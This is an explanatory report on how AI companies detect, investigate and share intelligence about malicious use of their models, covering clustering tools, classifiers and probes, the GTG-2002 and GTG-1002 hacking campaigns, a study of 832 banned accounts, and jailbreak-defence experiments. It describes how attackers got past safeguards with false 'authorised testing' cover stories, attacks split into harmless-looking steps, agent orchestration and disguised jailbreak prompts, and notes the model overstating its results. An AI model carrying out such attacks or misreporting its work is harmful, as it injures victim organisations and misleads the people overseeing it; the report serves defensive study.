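# How AI companies learn from malicious use of their models and share what they learn

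## How an AI company finds misuse and what it can change afterwards

Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that run large AI models and give other people access to them through chat websites, phone apps and programming interfaces. Most users want help with code, letters or homework, but a few want help with hacking, fraud or propaganda. Misuse is any use of a model that breaks the provider's rules and aims at harm. Providers employ investigators who look for misuse, ban the accounts they catch and keep the evidence, because a record of how one group worked may help the provider block the next group that tries the same thing, or help another company spot it.

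Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts misuse. Threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks, how, and with what tools, which defenders gather to act on. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing an account.

### What a provider can and cannot see

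Every prompt, reply and tool call passes through the provider's systems. Tool calls are the commands a model issues when it searches the web, runs a program or opens a file for a user. The provider also holds information about the user's account. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 covers contact details, payment information, prompts and replies, feedback, and data about the user's device and connection. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

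A provider can see only what happens on its own service. Once someone copies a phishing email out of the chat window, the provider does not learn whether they sent it or whether anybody fell for it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper about Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, lists this among the limits that better software would not remove. It adds that a provider cannot be certain of a user's intent and may miss harm when someone spreads the work over several companies' models.

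A provider also cannot review the text of conversations it does not keep. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes should be gone from the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag the chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic generally stores no prompts or replies but still keeps the results of its safety filters. An investigator can then see that a filter flagged a conversation but generally cannot read it.

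In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed that gap for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for them because some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise from September 2026. The stored conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems search them for patterns and send any alert to the customer's staff, without Anthropic employees needing to review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system in August, in which OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity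 of an alert. OpenAI had not yet published the technical detail, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the claim until it did.

Both designs protect customers' secrets but give the provider less evidence. If the provider receives only a category and a severity, its engineers have no text they can use to improve a filter unless the customer chooses to share the conversation.

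### The cycle from detection to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps in the team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and, when relevant, share. In an invented example, forty accounts on a chat service each ask the model, a few times a day, for a polite letter reminding a building firm about an unpaid invoice and mentioning that the supplier has changed banks. A single gang runs all forty accounts, copies the invoices of real suppliers and owns the new bank account, but any one of the requests could come from a real bookkeeper.

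A filter that reads one message at a time will probably let every letter through. The gang shows up only when someone compares accounts, and Clio makes this kind of comparison. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard clustering method groups the similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a description, and an analyst browses the groups. On 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew in advance, Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

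Clio groups conversations by meaning, so rewording a prompt does not hide a campaign. In one case, it found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the accounts were a spam operation, and the company removed them.

To protect privacy when it uses Clio for general research, Anthropic discards small clusters and has a model check the summaries for personal information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the system that it can still leak private details despite such protections. In safety investigations, Anthropic deliberately drops both protections and links the results to individual accounts, so that investigators know, for example, which account to ban for spamming. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

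A related method, hierarchical summarisation, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Anthropic used it to monitor a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, a harm its instructions did not mention. Clio and hierarchical summarisation are both forms of offline monitoring, the review of conversations after they end.

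Clio needs many similar conversations before it shows anything, so it will miss a lone offender, however dangerous. Human investigators find some of the misuse it misses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how they look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare outside reports of attacks with the company's own records, and watch hacker forums and messaging channels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work a safety net for harms that the company's standard detection does not catch. In the invoice case, a bank might give investigators a lead by forwarding one of the letters.

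A cluster is only a lead, so investigators next read the conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues stress that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters. Suppose the investigators open a sample of the invoice conversations and find the same letter template in all forty accounts. The users paste in worried answers from building firms and ask for a reassuring reply. One user has also asked the model for a script that registers web domains one letter away from those of real suppliers. Together, these findings rule out the innocent explanation.

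To attribute the activity, the team links the accounts to each other and, if it can, to an actor it already knows. Here, three payment cards and one block of internet addresses tie the forty accounts together. Linking them to a single group is useful even if the team can't name it. Anthropic assigns labels to the actors in its own cases. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it describes one called GTG-20006 and judges the evidence consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Attribution may be getting harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded attacker, but Anthropic now considers this sign unreliable because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team.

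Then the provider bans the accounts. Each extra day of watching them gives the provider more evidence, but the gang may defraud another builder in that time. A ban can also lead to displacement, where the blocked misuse moves to another account, model or provider, and the original provider cannot follow the gang to a competitor. Some bans hit the wrong people. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 overturned bans, about 3%. The true share of mistakes could be higher or lower, because some honest users never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

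### Where the provider can apply the lesson

The step that Anthropic calls "strengthen" can mean several different changes, which vary in how fast a provider can make them and how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) surveys most of these changes. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

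Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests that it should decline, or reward it for declining them. This is probably the slowest route, since a changed model needs fresh testing before release, and the change may have to wait for the next version. Users can also get around the training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. If developers train the model to refuse more, it starts to refuse legitimate requests such as medical questions. Refusal training would be a poor remedy for the invoice gang, because bookkeepers need a model that writes payment reminders. When a filter suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can instead add instructions to the text that steers the model in that conversation, which is faster because it requires no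 retraining.

Day to day, AI companies rely mostly on classifiers, automated filters that score a request or a reply for a kind of harm and can block or flag it. The simplest kind, a prompted classifier, is a language model with a written instruction to look for, say, invoice fraud. An engineer can rewrite that instruction in an afternoon, but each check takes computing time, and users may notice the delay. A classifier trained on examples takes longer to build but usually runs faster and uses less computing, and it can cut off a harmful reply while the model is still writing it. False positives, in which the filter wrongly flags or blocks a harmless request or account, affect honest users. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can get past prompted classifiers by spreading a task over several accounts, as the invoice gang does.

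Probes cost even less to run. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. The model already computes that activity to answer, so the only extra cost is the detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The best probes performed about as well as large Gemini models that read the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed similar probes. Retraining a probe is quick, but developers generally have to do it for every new version of the model. In the tests, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often got through. Cyber misuse is hard for any detector to identify because a request to attack a network looks much like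 a request to defend one, and defenders send far more requests than attackers do.

Analysts can change offline monitoring almost as soon as they think of a new question. After the invoice case, the team could search the past month's conversations for letters about changed bank details and have results within days. Users face no refusals or delays as a result. The drawback for honest users is that the company stores their conversations and uses software to read them. The results may also come too late to help the victims.

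Account checks work before anyone types a prompt. A provider can block the gang's three payment cards within minutes, or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government document, possibly a live selfie and, for businesses, a registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would ask this of a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. An honest person in that position must provide a template of their face to get their account back, while a thief using a stolen access key avoids the check.

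A provider can also reserve risky abilities for users it has vetted. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology that let the company offer it broadly, while Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards. A provider needs time to write the criteria and check applicants, but it can then admit or remove one customer without affecting others. Vetting burdens honest people who cannot easily prove what they do, such as security researchers with no employer.

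### Why most alarms are false

Because misuse is rare, even a very good filter is unreliable on its own. A hypothetical provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read them all.

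Now the provider sends every alarm to a slower and more careful check, which keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real, and a reviewer can read them in two working days. But the provider misses about ten malicious conversations instead of five.

Real systems follow the same plan. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, a light classifier read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier that needed more computation. The final version uses a probe in place of the light classifier. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation, which had also increased the computation needed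 by 23%. Applied to the 10 million invented conversations, those rates would give 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. Honest users would be flagged far less often, but if only 100 conversations were malicious, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 flags would still be wrong.

The arithmetic depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the careful check wrongly flags the same innocent conversations as the quick one, it will keep far more than 1% of the false alarms, so it helps to pair detectors of different kinds. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and a large language model only for the uncertain ones. They needed the large model less than 10% of the time, and the pair missed fewer attacks than the large model did alone.

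Counting flags by account helps as well. Suppose the 100 malicious conversations come from five accounts with 20 each, and honest users also have 20 each. If the provider looks only at accounts with three or more flags, the quick filter should find all five bad accounts and, on average, fewer than one of the roughly 500,000 honest ones. The real number of honest accounts will be higher, because false alarms do not fall at random. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers repeatedly flagged people who wanted advice on a CV, programmers with questions about security or networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed the combat statistics of monsters. Someone who discusses the game every week will keep being flagged and can reach the three-flag threshold. The researchers found these groups by having a model rate how worrying each conversation was and looking for clusters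 where the rating and the classifier disagreed. The same comparison exposed misses, such as translations of sexually explicit text, so engineers can use it to reduce both false alarms and misses.

### What one company can pass to another

By the end of the invoice case, the investigators have several pieces of information that a bank or a rival provider could use, subject to legal limits on sharing. Each stays useful for a different length of time. The times below are rough estimates based on how easily an attacker can change what the information describes.

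| Evidence | In the invoice case | Goes stale in |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator of compromise: a concrete trace such as an internet address, domain or file fingerprint | The lookalike domains, the block of internet addresses | Hours to weeks |
| Behavioural signature: a pattern of actions that identifies an operation even when its accounts and addresses change | Many accounts, one letter template, victims' answers pasted back for a reply | Months |
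| Attack examples | The prompts and the model's replies | Months, and longer as training material |
| Trained filter | A classifier for invoice fraud | Months for one that reads text; the next model version for a probe |
| Warning about a named actor | The gang's online alias and usual targets | Often years |

Indicators are the easiest to send, because another company can load a list of domains straight into its own systems, but they are becoming less useful. GTG-20006, the espionage actor in Anthropic's 2026 report, ran AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware. When they had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A file fingerprint from such an operation could be useless by the time another company receives it. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful longer. The invoice gang can buy new domains in minutes, but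 it would have to invent a new fraud to stop asking for letters about changed bank details. However, the receiving company must turn the description into a search of its own data, which it can only do if it has kept that data.

Attack examples are the most useful to engineers, who can train a filter on a fairly small number of them. They are also the most sensitive to share, because the invoice prompts contain victims' names and replies. Sharing a finished filter avoids part of that problem. A filter that reads text could in principle run at any company, though the recipient would have to reset its threshold for its own users. A probe will not transfer, because it reads the internal activity of one particular model.

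A warning that names an actor stays useful longer than other kinds of warning, but it also does more damage when it is wrong. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that simply passed on the account holder's name would have warned its competitors about the company whose key was stolen, not about the criminals.

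## Anthropic's cyber investigations of 2025 and its study of 832 banned accounts

In 2025 Anthropic reported two hacking campaigns in which attackers had Claude carry out break-ins instead of only asking it for advice. In June 2026 it published a statistical study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. Anthropic changed its filters after each campaign and used the study to work out which signs of danger those filters should detect.

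### Extortion through a coding tool

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the model writes code, runs commands and reads the results until it has finished. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to attack other people's networks. In about a month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

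The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that it consulted throughout the work. The file listed preferred attack methods and gave a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to log in to a company network from outside, and picked out the vulnerable ones. Inside the networks, it collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. When a first attempt to hide a program from security software failed, it supplied other methods. It also sorted the stolen records and used the victims' financial data to work out how much each could pay. The demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them the way ransomware gangs usually do.

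Anthropic found the campaign through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, not through its routine filters. It found a Chinese group the same way, which had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Clio, the clustering tool, led investigators to a Russian-speaking malware developer. The discovery still came late, because samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

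The earliest detection in the August report relied on other companies' evidence. In October 2024, North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains, some of which Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Shared indicators kept this group off Claude but did not end its campaign, which outside researchers say went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

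After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts and sent technical indicators to partners. It also added a detection method meant to bring similar behaviour into its standard enforcement process, and started work on a classifier tailored to this kind of attack. It is unclear how far the classifier had got. The company wrote in the full report that it "began developing" one, but in a shorter announcement of the same findings Anthropic (2025) described it as already developed. Anthropic (2025) also added a section on attacks against computers and networks to its usage policy, effective 15 September 2025, citing risks it had described in a threat report that March.

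### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

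The group had built its own software framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to many instances of Claude Code. The instances used ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. On its own, a job such as checking whether a password works looks like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, a cover story similar to the one in the extortion case.

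Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to exploit a weakness that Claude had found or which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

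That percentage makes the operation sound more automatic than it was, because it leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said people had done it. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the model had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. It had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Klein still thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people.

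Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more detail in December 2025. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic runs several detectors for cyber misuse, including classifiers and YARA rules (patterns that security teams write to recognise malware), and one of them triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also shared indicators with other leading AI companies with which it had agreements.

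An automated alarm is an improvement on the extortion case, where staff had to search for the misuse themselves, and the summer's work on detection may explain the change. But Graham did not name the detector in his written testimony, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the classifier Anthropic had begun to build a few months earlier.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden its location behind a private network, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model about their purpose. Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately, but such a rule would mostly flag defenders.

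In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also started developing ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts. This last project most directly addresses how GTG-1002 avoided notice.

### The complaint about missing indicators

Security researchers quickly objected that they could do little with the November report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise and that existing products could detect the techniques it described. The Stack collected similar complaints. A researcher who writes as djnn listed what such reports normally contain, such as domains, file fingerprints, tool names and a mapping to a standard catalogue of techniques. djnn found none of these in the report. OpenAI had published a threat report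 with such a mapping the month before.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the complaint, because other AI companies could look for the same group on their own services, though only if they had an agreement that gave them the indicators. Private sharing also left outsiders unable to check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures, which would have told her more about this than a list of internet addresses.

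In its June 2026 study, Anthropic mapped GTG-1002's activity to 30 standard techniques and described one of the group's routes in detail. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network, collected access keys there and used them to reach further systems. Defenders can check for the same route, although Anthropic published the description more than six months after its first report. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators of compromise alongside its new cyber cases.

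### How Anthropic mapped and scored the accounts

The catalogue that djnn had in mind is MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It is organised into 14 tactics, the goals an attacker has at different stages, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords or taking data out. Under each tactic are techniques, the methods for reaching that goal, and many of these have more specific sub-techniques. Every technique has a number, so if two companies both report T1566, the number for phishing, they know they mean the same method even if they use different names for the attacker.

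*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and investigators found others. Anthropic's researchers included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques, so the sample is neither complete nor random. For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

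| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% |

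Most of this activity was preparation. 560 accounts used AI to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The methods were mostly familiar. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, used 11 months of the same data in its yearly report on data breaches, and TechTarget reported that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon concluded that attackers mainly used AI to automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. According to CGTN (2026), it added that rapid progress in AI might make this conclusion obsolete.

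Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat from the user, including clear malicious intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model could help with the requested harm and on the product used, with more points for tools that can act automatically. The last 30 depend on the actual or possible damage.

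Anthropic adds such factors together, whereas security analysts often multiply them because an attack fails if any one is missing. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce a program that could spread from computer to computer. Multiplying would give a score of zero because the user has no harmful intent, but adding still gives a score high enough for someone to look at what the model produced. The drawback is that the score measures how worried Anthropic thinks it should be and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

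The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Techniques also shifted toward higher risk, but by less. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network grew by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the building of attack tools by 12%. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves. One possible explanation for the much larger jump in risk is that the line between low and medium risk is close to the average score of 46.8, so a rise of a few points would move many accounts across it.

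### Why orchestration matters more than skill

Skill and the number of techniques used, the traditional measures for ranking attackers, were only weakly correlated with risk in this sample. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so as not to compare it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

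The correlation is probably weak because the model supplies the knowledge, so a beginner's list of techniques can resemble an expert's. The way Anthropic measured skill may also have weakened it. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who gives an agent short instructions could look like a beginner.

The researchers learned more from the stage at which an attacker used AI. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, almost ten points above the overall average, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well. Part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, because Anthropic gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. Lateral movement is still worth taking seriously as a warning sign, because someone moving through a network has already broken in, whereas someone writing malware may never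 use it.

GTG-1002 scored the full 100 points, though many medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as its 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out for its orchestration. Its framework linked reconnaissance, break-in, password theft and data collection so that Claude could go from one to the next with little human input, which let the attack run against many targets at once. ATT&CK has no technique number for orchestration. It can record that an attacker stole passwords and then used them, but not that an AI agent decided to do so. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

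The argument for orchestration relies heavily on this one case. The argument gained some support in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The same finding suggests that orchestration could lose its value as a warning sign. Attackers no longer have to build a framework themselves, because free ones such as PentAGI offer much of the same automation. If most attackers use one, its presence will not help investigators decide whom to look at first.

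### What the study changed in the filters

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most closely associated with high scores. These include remote control of other machines, theft of stored passwords, and web shells, which are small programs that an attacker leaves on a web server to get back in. Each was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. They also report that the company is developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK does not cover, such as long chains of steps without human input, agents deciding on their own to change target, and attacks run through MCP tools.

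The expanded filters will be more useful for ranking cases than for finding them. A detector for lateral movement would have flagged at most 54 of the 832 accounts. It would also flag penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks. Anthropic therefore separates requests by how likely they are to have an honest purpose. On its most capable models, filters block activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft as requests come in. Anthropic handles riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through a Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can keep using the models.

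Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that security professionals still set off the safeguards on Claude Fable during routine work that would be no use to an attacker. The law firm based this on its own tests and gave no rate, so how often this happens is unknown.

### What a sample of caught accounts can show

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and whose activity it knew about in enough detail. The 832 accounts therefore cannot show how much misuse the company missed.

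Selection also affects which techniques look common. Malware is fairly easy to recognise in a conversation, while a password check inside a network may look like an administrator's daily work. GTG-1002 divided its attack into small jobs so that each would look routine. The low 6.5% for lateral movement could mean that few attackers use AI for it, or that Anthropic catches few of those who do. Users who asked one or two malicious questions and left probably gave the researchers too little to map, and their absence would raise the typical number of techniques per account.

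The rise in risk is even harder to interpret, because Anthropic's detectors changed during the year. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half-year. In the first half, the provider catches 400 of the low-risk attackers and 200 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of those it catches are higher-risk. It then improves its filters for serious attacks. In the second half, it catches 400 low-risk attackers and 510 higher-risk ones, which raises the higher-risk share of those caught to 56%. These shares almost exactly match Anthropic's, even though the attackers in the example have not changed.

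Better detection probably explains part of the increase in the share of dangerous accounts. Anthropic worked on its cyber detection after the extortion case and again after GTG-1002, and much of that work would have taken effect in the second half of the study. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to the growth in techniques that an attacker can use only after getting into a network, but a filter that got better at spotting those techniques would produce the same growth. A higher share of dangerous accounts also doesn't support their statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing. To show that, they would need an estimate of all misuse, including misuse that went undetected.

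The data also leaves out attackers who never used Claude. Mishcon de Reya noted that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable ones do. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she thought a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would have built its own system, and that she suspected GTG-1002 wanted to be noticed. If she is right, the best-documented state operation in the study may be unusual because it was easy to find.

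The study is more reliable as a description of the people Anthropic caught. It shows that many of them used AI at several stages of an attack, and that the number of techniques an account used would have been a poor guide to which accounts to investigate first. It cannot show whether the new classifiers work, and Anthropic does not give a detection rate from before and after a change in any of these publications. The company could measure one by running its old and new classifiers over stored conversations from GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, mixed with legitimate security work, and counting the attacks caught and the false alarms. A good result would show that the new classifiers were better at detecting those two campaigns, but the next attacker will use different prompts, so the test would also need attacks that the engineers had not seen when they built the classifiers.

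## Experiments that teach filters from observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a provider that has seen one attack can block others like it. Attackers had broken many new jailbreak defences within hours of release. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, proposed that providers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appeared, instead of looking for a filter nobody could beat.

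### From one example to a thousand

The experiment covered six known kinds of jailbreak, such as writing a request in code or steering a long conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. The researchers protected three language models with an input filter, a separate model that reads each prompt before the main model answers. Another language model took one successful example of each kind of attack, summarised how it worked, and tried to write 1,000 imitations of it that asked for other harmful things. The researchers then trained the filter on these imitations, mixed with harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

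In the first test, attackers used the same methods as in the training examples to make new requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240. In the second test, the attackers also changed their methods, for instance by using a different code, and the share fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because the filter had trained on prompts from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

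Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, repeated many times, compared with 1.3% when they used the imitations. The researchers also had a model write text patterns that matched the attacks. These patterns cut the success rate at least 15-fold in the first test but did much worse when the attack methods changed, probably because a pattern depends on exact wording.

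Every attack in the second test was a variation on a method from the training data. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a provider can block variations on attacks it has seen, but it did not test the filter on a kind of attack for which it had no example. It also assumed that the provider finds out about the first successful attack. Finding out was the hard part in the 2025 extortion case, because Anthropic's routine filters missed the campaign. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when an attacker needs a model's help many times, which gives the provider a chance to react. Rapid response would come too late if a single answer could do great damage.

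### Filters built from written rules

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to keep anyone from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the list permits high-school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. Software then translates them, rephrases them and disguises them with known jailbreak methods. Of the two filters trained on this material, one reads the prompt and the other scores the reply as the model writes it. Without the permitted categories, the filters refuse too many innocent questions.

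Engineers can use an observed attack in this process in two ways. If the attacker asked for something the rules do not cover, the engineers add a rule and generate new examples. If the attacker disguised a forbidden request in a new way, the engineers describe the disguise in the instructions for a model that invents practice attacks.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the roughly 183 active participants together spent around 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website,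 too much for a usable product.

The team then trained a practical version on rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without filters blocked 14%. The attempts included methods that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The filters added the 0.38% of extra refusals and 23% of extra computing mentioned in the first section. The block rate is encouraging, but it was measured on a different system than the one people had spent thousands of hours attacking.

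Later testers found that attackers could exploit the division between the two filters by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model reply in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they put a lighter check in front of it, at first a small filter and later a probe. They chose a probe after earlier Anthropic work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that simple probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra compute.

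The table compares the four designs. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
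| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

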